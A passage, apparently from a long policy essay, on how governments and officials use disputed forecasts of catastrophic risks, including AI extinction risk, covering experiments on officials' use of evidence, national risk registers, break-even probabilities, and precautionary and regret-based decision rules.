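People might well respond to these numbers. In the budget experiments by Elga and colleagues, participants considered both the baseline risk and the effect of money, though they gave the baseline too little weight. Those experiments described unnamed disasters with figures, whereas Friedman gave participants the names of disasters without figures. A realistic test would include both names and figures.

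### Errors to correct or values to respect

If public priorities rest on factual mistakes, governments should inform people better and perhaps follow expert estimates in the meantime. If they reflect values, correcting the mistakes will achieve little, and forecasts can't provide the justification governments would need to override them. Friedman favours the explanation based on values for most risks. People can know that terrorism kills few Americans and still believe that its victims have a stronger claim to protection than motorcyclists, who knowingly accept a risk.

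If citizens think a death from terrorism is worse than an ordinary death, a cost-benefit analysis can give it more weight. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million. At that value, and counting only deaths, spending $100 billion a year on counterterrorism is worthwhile if it prevents about 8,500 deaths a year. If citizens think each death from terrorism is ten times as bad as an ordinary death, the spending needs to prevent about 850. How many deaths it actually prevents is a factual question for people who study terrorism, however strongly voters feel about the victims.

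Counterterrorism spending may be why terrorism kills so few people, in which case last year's deaths understate the risk without it. But Friedman also asked where the government should spend an extra $1 billion, and terrorism still came seventh. So voters seem to want more protection than they already have.

Value judgments can depend on mistaken beliefs. In Friedman's follow-up survey, people tended to call a risk unfair when its victims had no control over their exposure. Someone killed by an AI system built by a company on another continent would have had very little control, yet AI ranked 93rd for unfairness. Respondents may not have pictured how AI could kill anyone. If so, they scored it low more because they didn't know about the danger than because they didn't care about its victims.

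One way to tell errors from values is to check which answers stay the same when people get new information or the wording changes. Friedman suggests giving more weight to judgments that are stable and coherent. By this standard, the unprompted view that extinction is little worse than near-extinction should get less weight, because a few added sentences changed so many answers. The high priority people gave to terrorism should get more, since it appeared in answers to both spending questions, though the homeland security workshops suggest it might weaken once people have studied the alternatives.

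A government could reasonably ask the public how much worse a deliberate attack is than an accident, or extinction than a disaster with survivors. It could ask specialists how likely each event is and how much spending would reduce the risk. It would then have to deal with differences in the public's values. In Friedman's survey, Democrats ranked climate change sixth for spending and Republicans ranked it 69th. The combined ranking of 38th reflects neither party's priorities, and a budget based on it would satisfy few people in either.

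## What policymakers do with forecasts

Officials and legislators control most of the spending that forecasts of catastrophe might influence, and they seldom have long to decide. One forecasting practitioner says a policy official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The effect of a forecast then depends on how the official interprets the number. Researchers have run several good experiments on this, though with ordinary programmes and foreign-policy questions rather than catastrophes.

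### How much more an official will pay for a better programme

A programme that helps ten times as many people should normally be worth about ten times as much. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether officials value programmes this way. They recruited 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies who work with evidence about programmes. Each read descriptions of six imaginary programmes, such as one that cares for people with Alzheimer's disease, and chose the highest price at which they would fund each one, from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

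The descriptions included how many people a programme would reach, how long its effects would last and whether it achieved the final goal or only a step towards it. Toma and Bell varied these details so that the best version of each programme was 1,000 times as effective as the worst. They measured officials' responses as an elasticity, which is 1 if prices rise in proportion to impact and 0 if they don't change. The table shows the elasticities and the price rises they imply.

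| | Elasticity | Price rise for 10 times the impact | Price rise for 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no help | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 10 times |
| Officials with an impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 39 times |
| Officials comparing two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 59 times |
| Members of the public, no help | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 4 times |

The calculator showed the annual cost per person helped at each possible price, which officials could have worked out from the description. Their weak response to a programme's size may partly reflect what they want, since someone might value launching a programme whatever its size. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the calculator made a difference without adding any information. Part of the problem must be that the arithmetic is hard to do while reading.

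The side-by-side result is less useful for real budgets because officials saw the same programme twice with different numbers, which made it obvious what to compare. The comparison is less obvious for someone choosing between a vaccine programme and a nuclear treaty, but they could still use a calculator that gave the cost per expected death averted for both. Only 13% of the people invited completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in evidence.

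If officials respond to probabilities as weakly as they do to impact, much of the dispute over forecasts would have little effect on their decisions. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. With an elasticity of 0.33, officials who believed the experts would pay only about twice as much for prevention as officials who believed the superforecasters. Such a weak response would limit the damage from bad forecasts, but it would also mean that officials made poor use of good ones.

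### What officials do with new evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs*, studied how people revise an estimate. They recruited 400 participants through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers, many of them mid-level government staff, made up 21% of the participants, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Policymakers started with higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of those expectations, although they knew less about the subject.

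In the main experiment, participants estimated how much a programme such as school meals would raise enrolment. They then saw imaginary study results that were better or worse than they had predicted, and estimated again. Their estimates moved further towards the better results than towards the worse ones. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is. Neither finding is very firm, because each is statistically significant only under some ways of handling unusual answers.

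Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of these two errors after six studies of cash payments to families. A typical participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, while someone who weighed the evidence correctly would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Overestimating a programme by 9% hardly matters for catastrophic risks, where some forecasts are many times higher than others. The false precision could matter more, because an official who remembers only the XPT experts' 3% median for extinction from AI, and forgets how widely they disagreed, may see no reason to pay for research that could narrow the range of their forecasts.

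Participants gave more weight to precision when they saw the number of people in each study instead of a confidence interval. Showing the number of participants is helpful for a trial of school meals but risky for a forecast of extinction. An official who reads that 169 people took part in XPT might trust its medians as if they came from a trial of that size, although XPT collected opinions about an unprecedented event rather than observations of it.

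Policymakers also care a great deal about who recommends a programme. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes and found that they would accept a 5.4-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended the programme. Most programmes don't raise enrolment by that much. Policymakers would give up 6.4 points for an evaluation from their own country. No country has local evidence about an AI catastrophe, so a minister will probably rely heavily on advisers. A forecasting group that wants to influence a ministry might do better to involve the ministry's own scientists than to recruit more superforecasters.

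Evidence sometimes changes policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities and found that local officials were willing to pay for research findings. Telling mayors that reminder letters to taxpayers work, and giving them templates, also led more municipalities to send the letters. Toma and Bell describe the effects of this kind of information as modest. Reminder letters are also a very easy policy to adopt because they cost little, offend few people and bring in money soon, whereas a measure against engineered pandemics may show no visible result for decades.

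### Numbers instead of words

Some intelligence officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that a number will look more scientific than it is and make leaders too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. A randomly chosen group saw the chances in words such as "likely", and the others saw numbers such as 65%.

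In a group of 199 officials, stating probabilities as numbers rather than words lowered average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the other 208, who read three scenarios each, it lowered support for action by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that numeric probabilities make officials more careful, and no sign that they make them rash. One possible reason is that officials take "likely" to mean a probability higher than 65%.

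The analysts' estimates of the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location ranged from 50% to 80%, so the result is weak evidence of how an official would interpret a 0.38% chance. It is also unclear what caution would mean for a catastrophic risk. In the experiment, a cautious official held back from a dangerous operation, but an official worried about pandemics might show caution by paying for vaccines now or by waiting for a better forecast.

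The one clear drawback of numbers was that participants who made their own estimates in percentages were more overconfident than those who used words. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured overconfidence among 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. From 2015 to 2023, the officials judged the chances that statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Measured by Brier score, 68% of the officials would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

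Friedman had some of the officials first spend about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Lower scores are better, so the training helped, but both groups did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Officials answered the survey quickly, and they presumably take more care over real decisions. Few of the questions were about very rare events, so the results also don't show that officials underestimate the risk of extinction. But the results strengthen Karger's point about officials' unstated beliefs, which may be considerably less accurate than the published forecasts, at least on checkable questions.

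Officials made much the same mistakes as other people in all these experiments. Federal employees responded to impact somewhat more than the public did, but still weakly, and the NATO officials were about as overconfident as people recruited online, so research on the public is a better guide to officials than it might seem. In the budget experiments by Elga and colleagues, members of the public responded only about a quarter as strongly as they should have to the baseline chance of surviving a disaster. Officials would probably make a similar, perhaps smaller, mistake. Researchers could test this by giving officials Toma and Bell's calculator and a choice between measures that reduce risks of less than 1%.

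### An optimist's 15%

People can interpret the same probability very differently. Lina Khan said that her 15% estimate of the chance of AI doom made her a techno-optimist. That estimate is five times the XPT experts' median for extinction from AI and about 40 times the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor, who discuss her remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

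Khan may have been comparing herself with people who think disaster more likely than not, and "doom" has no agreed definition. But if she meant extinction, a 15% risk could justify spending trillions of dollars in a cost-benefit calculation, even though it can sound reassuring as a description of someone's outlook. With all American lives valued at $2.3 quadrillion, reducing the risk by a hundredth, from 15% to 14.85%, would be worth about $3.5 trillion before discounting.

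Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer blunt statements without numbers, like the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on AI risk. But leaving out the number would not have helped in Khan's case, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known how much danger she thought an optimist could accept. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said at a panel in June 2026 that well-known experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility" because a definite number could damage their reputation (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

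A better remedy is to tell officials what a number implies. A briefing could compare a 15% risk with the risk from a familiar danger, include the value of reducing that 15% risk by a hundredth, and describe how good the evidence is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from analysts' confidence in it. An asteroid forecast and an AI forecast might both be 1%, but the first could come from thousands of observed impacts and the second from a dispute between people who say 0.01% and 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this distinction and say that confidence in AI forecasts suffers because the evidence is weak and reasonable opinions vary widely. An official might spend the same on prevention in both cases but much more on research into AI, because new evidence could change that forecast substantially.

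### Britain's five bands of likelihood

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, published with it, explains that officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The five likelihood scores represent chances of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, over the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for everything else. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score, "catastrophic".

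These bands suit floods and power cuts better than the risks XPT's forecasters studied. The table shows some of their forecasts for 2100 as five-year probabilities, assuming a constant risk from 2022.

| Forecast | By 2100 | Over five years | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.02% | Below 0.2% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.195% | Below 0.2% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.14% | Below 0.2% |
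| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 0.26% | 0.2–1% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 0.8% | 0.2–1% |

The eightfold disagreement about extinction disappears because both forecasts fall into the lowest band. The impact scale also hides differences at the top. In 2026 the government raised the score for a water supply failure to 5, the same as for a pandemic and the highest score that even human extinction could receive.

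Officials also deliberately exclude highly unlikely extremes. They rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that they consider plausible. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. The grid has no separate entry for AI. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a different method, though it also considers how AI could worsen acute events such as cyber attacks.

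A high rating doesn't lead directly to a budget. Neither score measures how much a given sum would reduce the risk. The guide says the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, and maintains stockpiles and expert response teams for any emergency. An earlier edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), discusses "response capability requirements" in the same chapter as the ratings. The Cabinet Office reports on its progress separately, in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

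Preparing for consequences that different disasters share makes the exact probabilities less important, since a backup generator is useful whatever caused the power cut. This is an advantage when forecasts are poor, but the approach favours response over prevention. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, helps against only one kind of disaster, so an official would need an estimate of that particular risk to justify it.

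Reviewers have criticised the scenarios and the time horizon. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and recommended assessing a range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case. The current register no longer assumes that a pandemic would be influenza, and according to the guide, the share of people who fall ill could be above or below half. But planners still work from one main scenario. The researchers Boyd and Wilson argued in 2023 that national assessments should include global catastrophes. They also recommended longer time horizons, less secrecy and wider consultation with experts and the public.

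### The assessment that Congress ordered

The United States has tried a longer horizon, of 30 years, in an assessment required by the 2022 Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (U.S. Code, 2022). The act passed with support from both parties and makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, responsible for coordinating the work. The Department of Homeland Security published the first assessment in late October 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). Van Abel and colleagues at RAND wrote the assessment, which covers six hazards.

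Thirty years is long enough for some of these dangers to show up. XPT's AI experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which comes to only 0.9% over five years if the risk is constant. A published assessment also answers part of the complaint about secrecy. But officials can't directly compare RAND's conclusions with XPT's forecasts, because RAND set no death toll for a global catastrophe.

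The Act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, an exercise to test it and recommendations to Congress. It has no rule for how likely a catastrophe must be before the government spends more, or for how to divide money between hazards. Congress decides both in its ordinary budget, where warnings about the next 30 years compete with the coming year's needs. At the Harvard panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that officials spend most of their time on events that are both likely and serious. She judges success by the harm avoided, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000, which a rating of the hazard doesn't measure.

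### The dispute over forecasting's usefulness

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that donors in the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute, without clearly improving any decisions. The critic contrasted this with the results of other causes, such as the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The critic thought forecasting had survived because it is an enjoyable game that feels useful, and that if it worked, donors would pay for forecasts on important questions instead of more platforms.

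The institute's chief executive replied that its research had informed AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more powerful. The institute had also advised senior US national security officials and presented its work to government agencies, including the Congressional Budget Office. Much of the evidence is confidential, though the institute has shown details to its funders. The chief executive conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" and was unsure whether it would be large enough in future.

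The best public example is a grant programme in which Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for better tests of AI. XPT's forecasts had suggested that AI systems would soon get top scores on most existing tests, and that progress on those tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. The institute says it was told that these findings helped to inspire the programme, and the funder's public description cites XPT.

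This is reasonable evidence that forecasts influenced a decision. The forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve, but their forecasts were still useful because the tests would become obsolete even on the slower timetable they predicted. However, the funder was deciding which research to fund, and used forecasts of test scores, not of the probability of a catastrophe. The citation doesn't show what the funder would have done without the tournament, or whether the grants achieved more than the best alternative use of the money.

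The claims about AI companies are harder to judge. One commenter suspected that the institute had made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters put the chance of extinction so low. The chief executive answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree. That addresses the specific worry, but outsiders still can't see which safeguards changed or how, so they can't tell whether the institute's influence improved the policies.

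The chief executive also argued that critics should compare forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose effects are also hard to trace. This is a fair reply to the comparison with malaria nets, but it isn't evidence that forecasting is worth the money, since think tanks may not be worth it either. To repay $100 million, forecasts would have to make $10 billion of other spending 1% more effective. That seems possible given how much governments and donors may spend on AI, but nobody has publicly shown that it has happened.

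The founder of two companies that run forecasting systems for businesses and governments gave a different explanation. Over 20 years the companies had worked with more than 150 organisations. Clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers ignored accurate forecasts of product demand, delays and overspending when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

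This account fits the experiments, in which officials often made poor use of evidence even when they had nothing to lose. But the founder has a product to sell, and clients may not tell a supplier that its forecasts were bad. The founder may also remember the ignored forecasts that came true and forget the ones that didn't. Still, if the founder is even partly right, donors have spent too much on making forecasts more accurate and too little on getting organisations to use them. AI systems that produce forecasts cheaply would not solve that problem.

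Karger suggested at the Harvard panel that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about instead of from the academic literature. The founder would go further and have leaders agree in advance how a forecast will change their decision. Both ideas are sensible, but there is little public evidence for either. A researcher who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science studies knew of no randomised trial of forecasting's effect on decisions, though one was being prepared. The researcher also knew of organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year and were interested in forecasts, but expected most of these organisations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

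A foundation could run a simple trial to test whether forecasts affect its funding decisions. Its staff would record which grants they planned to make, read forecasts for a random half of the proposals, and then make their final decisions on all of them. If they changed their minds no more often about the proposals with forecasts than about the others, the forecasts had no effect on funding. If they did so more often, independent reviewers could check a few years later whether the changes were improvements. The foundation could publish the totals without breaching applicants' confidentiality.

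## Ways to decide when the probability is disputed

Officials can sometimes decide whether to fund a measure without settling how likely the catastrophe is. They work out the break-even probability, which is the baseline risk above which the measure is worth its cost, and check whether the competing forecasts fall on the same side of it. At the superforecasters' 0.73% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, removing a hundredth of the risk was worth $8.4 billion to the United States. This value is proportional to the risk, so the break-even probability is

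0.73% × cost ÷ $8.4 billion

A measure that costs $1 billion breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is about 0.09%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.73% and the AI experts' estimate of 5% are both far above that, so both groups should support the measure, even though the experts' estimate is almost seven times as high. If the same measure costs $20 billion, it breaks even at about 1.7%, and only the experts should support it. The measure is worth $8.4 billion at the superforecasters' estimate and $57 billion at the experts', so the disagreement affects the decision only if the price is between those two amounts.

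The break-even probability also depends on how well the measure works. If the $1 billion removed only a thousandth of the risk, the measure would break even at 0.9%, and the superforecasters' forecast would be too low to justify the spending. An official who knows roughly what a measure costs but has to guess its effect may therefore learn more from studying the measure than from seeking better forecasts of the catastrophe.

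### From a range to a single estimate

When the break-even probability lies between the forecasts, the official has to decide how much weight to give each one. President Obama faced this problem in 2011, when his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. He complained that the numbers confused him, and he treated the odds as even. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that when a choice must be made immediately, a range of probabilities always implies a single probability.

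They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who can't tell the urns apart has a 60% chance of drawing red, and should bet as if there were one urn with 60% red. If the 80% figure is twice as credible as the 40% one, the chance rises to 67%. Averaging four of the estimates that Obama heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) gives 69%, well above the 50% he settled on. The average should arguably be higher still, because the lowest estimate came from analysts whom the government had told to be sceptical.

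The $20 billion measure breaks even if the experts' forecast gets a weight of about 24% in an average of the two forecasts. An official who thinks the experts are at least a third as likely to be right as the superforecasters should therefore pay for it. The dispute remains, but the official only has to judge roughly how much to trust each group, rather than settle on a precise probability, which nobody can do.

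### Belief and plausibility

A single estimate hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report two numbers alongside the probability. "Belief" measures how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, and "plausibility" is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

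Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so your belief that you will roll a star is 1/6. Four faces could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The roll is random, but the gap between belief and plausibility comes entirely from ignorance about the hidden faces.

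Lohn divides an expert's opinion about a catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is C/(C + N), so two opinions with very different amounts of ignorance can produce the same forecast of 25%.

| | Well-informed expert | Mostly ignorant expert |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe, C | 0.25 | 0.001 |
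| Certainty of no catastrophe, N | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 0.996 |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

Someone who had to accept or reject a prevention programme today, with no chance to reconsider, should treat these two forecasts alike if 25% is each expert's best estimate. The difference matters to anyone who can also pay for research. If a study added 0.003 to the second expert's certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the probability would fall from 25% to 14%, and if it added the same amount to the certainty that there will be one, the probability would rise to 57%. Research would not change the first expert's forecast, because that expert has nothing left to learn. A budget-holder who hears from the second expert should therefore spend more on research and prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

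The 25% is also less reliable for the second expert, because the calculation leaves out the ignorance. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give almost 50% and double the value of prevention. For the die, it would give 42% instead of 33%. An official who is given only the belief and plausibility still wouldn't know which method to use.

Combining several experts' views is even harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% of their belief to a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. One standard rule gives 4% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief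 of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Most experts on AI have read much the same arguments, so their evidence isn't independent. For such cases, Lohn suggests a different method that is closer to averaging.

Lohn recognises these problems and admits that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability, which they have practised more. High plausibility could also alarm a minister needlessly, because almost any unprecedented disaster is highly plausible in this sense, as nobody has much evidence against it. Lohn's practical advice is more modest and easier to accept. Officials should keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

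### When waiting is worthwhile

Uncertainty about a probability is a reason to wait only if someone can reduce it in time. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to say how much an estimate might change within a given period, which they call its responsiveness. They describe two situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%. In the first, analysts have no way left to learn more, and expect their estimate a month later to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, they have a 35% chance of confirming within the month that he is there and a 15% chance of ruling it out. The average of the possible future estimates is 70% in both situations, as it must be if the analysts are consistent, but a president has much more reason to wait in the second.

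Two presidential decisions followed this pattern. In 2007, American officials were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. President Bush didn't attack it, partly because the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb and analysts could keep watching it. President Obama was much less sure that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. But by spring 2011 his analysts had tried every practical way of learning more, and each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave, so Obama ordered the raid.

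The same reasoning applies to the $20 billion measure. An official who thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right expects a benefit of about $33 billion, so buying the measure now has an expected net gain of $12.7 billion. Learning first which group is right would add another $5.8 billion on average, because the official would not buy the measure if the superforecasters were right. If a year's delay reduces the benefit by 5%, waiting a year is better only if there is at least a 27% chance that the dispute will be resolved by then.

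The sceptics and the concerned group seem very unlikely to agree soon about the risk of human extinction from AI. Even the answer to the best question they found will probably leave nearly all of their disagreement in place in 2030, so waiting for them to agree could take decades. Waiting makes more sense for narrower questions. A trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work can finish within a year, and an official deciding on safeguards against engineered diseases might reasonably wait for it.

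Officials may treat disagreement among analysts as a reason to wait, even when the estimate is unlikely to change. In an experiment with 223 national security professionals, Friedman and Zeckhauser varied how much analysts disagreed and whether they expected their estimate to change. When the estimate could change, participants' willingness to delay was about 5.2 or 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it was unlikely to change, willingness to delay fell to 4.3 if the analysts mostly agreed, but only to 5.0 if they disagreed substantially. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible way to manage uncertainty. For catastrophic risks it could be harmful, because officials would keep postponing decisions over disagreements that more time won't resolve.

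### What governments owe to people who doubt the risk

People who would lose money or freedom under a policy may not care that officials averaged the forecasts correctly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials must be able to explain a forecast to the public, which they can't do unless the forecaster has explained it to them.

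Courts apply a similar standard. A jury should convict only on reliable evidence about that defendant, however likely guilt seems. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that decision theorists usually ignore the quality of the evidence once they have a probability, but that many people think a government shouldn't cause harm without concrete justification. Bush gave this kind of reason for not attacking al-Kibar. His policy allowed pre-emptive attacks only against imminent threats, and his intelligence chief expressed "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme, despite being personally sure of it.

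Break-even analysis partly answers this objection. A government that spends $1 billion to remove a hundredth of the AI risk only has to convince the public that the risk is above 0.09%, which is much easier to defend than a claim that it is 5%. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could still reject the lower figure.

The legitimacy argument is much stronger against a ban on open models than against a research programme, because a ban restricts particular companies and researchers, while a research programme costs each taxpayer a few dollars. Governments already fund plenty of research whose value reasonable people dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept using forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, for policies with lower stakes.

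Doing nothing also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If AI companies create even a small risk of killing everyone, people who reasonably think the risk is large have to bear it because the government accepted someone else's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs a better justification for using force than for declining to use it. That principle supports demanding good reasons for a restriction, but it doesn't show that a state needs no reasons for permitting a dangerous activity. States routinely restrict private activities that endanger others, including some that have never caused a disaster.

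### Policies for more than one level of risk

In an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Readers replied that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. They also argued that preparing for one future often makes things worse in another, so anyone who sets priorities is judging how likely each future is.

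An invented example shows how much this matters. Better computer security costs $1 billion, prevents $1.5 billion of ordinary crime and removes a thousandth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A safety programme also costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk, but has no other benefit. Limits on AI development cost $200 billion and remove a tenth of it. The table shows each policy's net benefit, with the catastrophe valued as before.

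| | Risk near zero | Risk of 0.73% | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | +$0.5 billion | +$1.3 billion | +$6.2 billion |
| Safety programme | −$1 billion | +$7.4 billion | +$56 billion |
| Limits on development | −$200 billion | −$116 billion | +$374 billion |

Only computer security passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. It is clearly worth buying, but a government that bought nothing else would leave 99.9% of the risk in place. To avoid a possible loss of $1 billion, it would also give up the safety programme, which both the superforecasters and the experts should support. People who buy insurance routinely pay a small premium for protection that may turn out to be unnecessary, and the safety programme is similar. The test is better used to find policies that everyone can accept immediately than to limit what governments may do.

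Some planners try to avoid probabilities by choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available at the same level of risk. If the government could choose only one policy, its largest possible regret would be $368 billion with computer security, $318 billion with the safety programme and about $200 billion with the limits on development. It would therefore choose the limits, even though they do harm at two of the three levels of risk. But if the highest estimate it took seriously were below about 3.9%, it would choose the safety programme. The choice therefore still depends on which probability estimates the government includes, and that is also disputed.

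In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of planning to government responses. They wrote scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered disease, loss of control and seizures of power, choosing them for variety instead of likelihood. They then rated how useful different capabilities would be in each scenario and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the rules. When they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions fell sharply in the ranking and containing AI systems already in use rose to the top.

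If this result held up, governments could start building some capabilities before they agreed on the risk. So far the study is only a pilot. The researchers did the rating themselves, covered 13 of 65 capabilities and say the specific ranking is tentative. They also gave every scenario equal weight, which is itself a judgment about importance. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise involved terrorism, which pushed the results towards counterterrorism capabilities. A finance ministry would also need more than a list of useful capabilities to decide whether to pay for them or for flood defences.

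Any of these methods can fail if nobody has thought of the disaster that happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Keeping the groups separate should stop the writers from inflating the probability of their own stories. The underwriters would still be guessing, but about a specific chain of events that others can examine and dispute. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

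### What precaution can settle

Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that governments should act against serious dangers before the evidence is conclusive. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a moderate version, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under this version, officials shouldn't wait until the probability is known, but they still have to estimate how much risk a measure removes to judge whether it is cost-effective. The principle therefore doesn't replace the break-even calculation.

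A stricter version of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something dangerous to prove that it is safe. This puts the burden of proof on AI companies, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on the government. Like their advice, it should be tested against both a high risk and a negligible one. If the risk is high, banning AI until someone proves it safe could save billions of lives. If the risk is negligible, the ban could cause many deaths by delaying new medical treatments, and nobody may ever be able to prove that an unprecedented technology is safe. The strict version is reasonable when the activity offers little benefit. When allowing the activity and banning it could both lead to deaths, the principle alone doesn't show which choice is more cautious.

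Caution can also distort forecasts. In their article on the search for bin Laden, Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that people tend to lower the probability of an outcome they hope for and raise the probability of one they fear. An analyst who does this confuses how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, and an official using the forecast may then add a second margin of safety without realising it. It is better to leave caution out of the probability estimate and apply it openly when valuing the harm.

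### An asteroid alarm that worked

Governments can also avoid arguing during a crisis by agreeing in advance which probability will trigger which response. Space agencies did this for asteroids in 2017, through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). Its thresholds depend on the probability, the object's size and the time left before a possible impact.

| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time before impact |
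|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit |
| Plan for emergencies on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Plan a space mission | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

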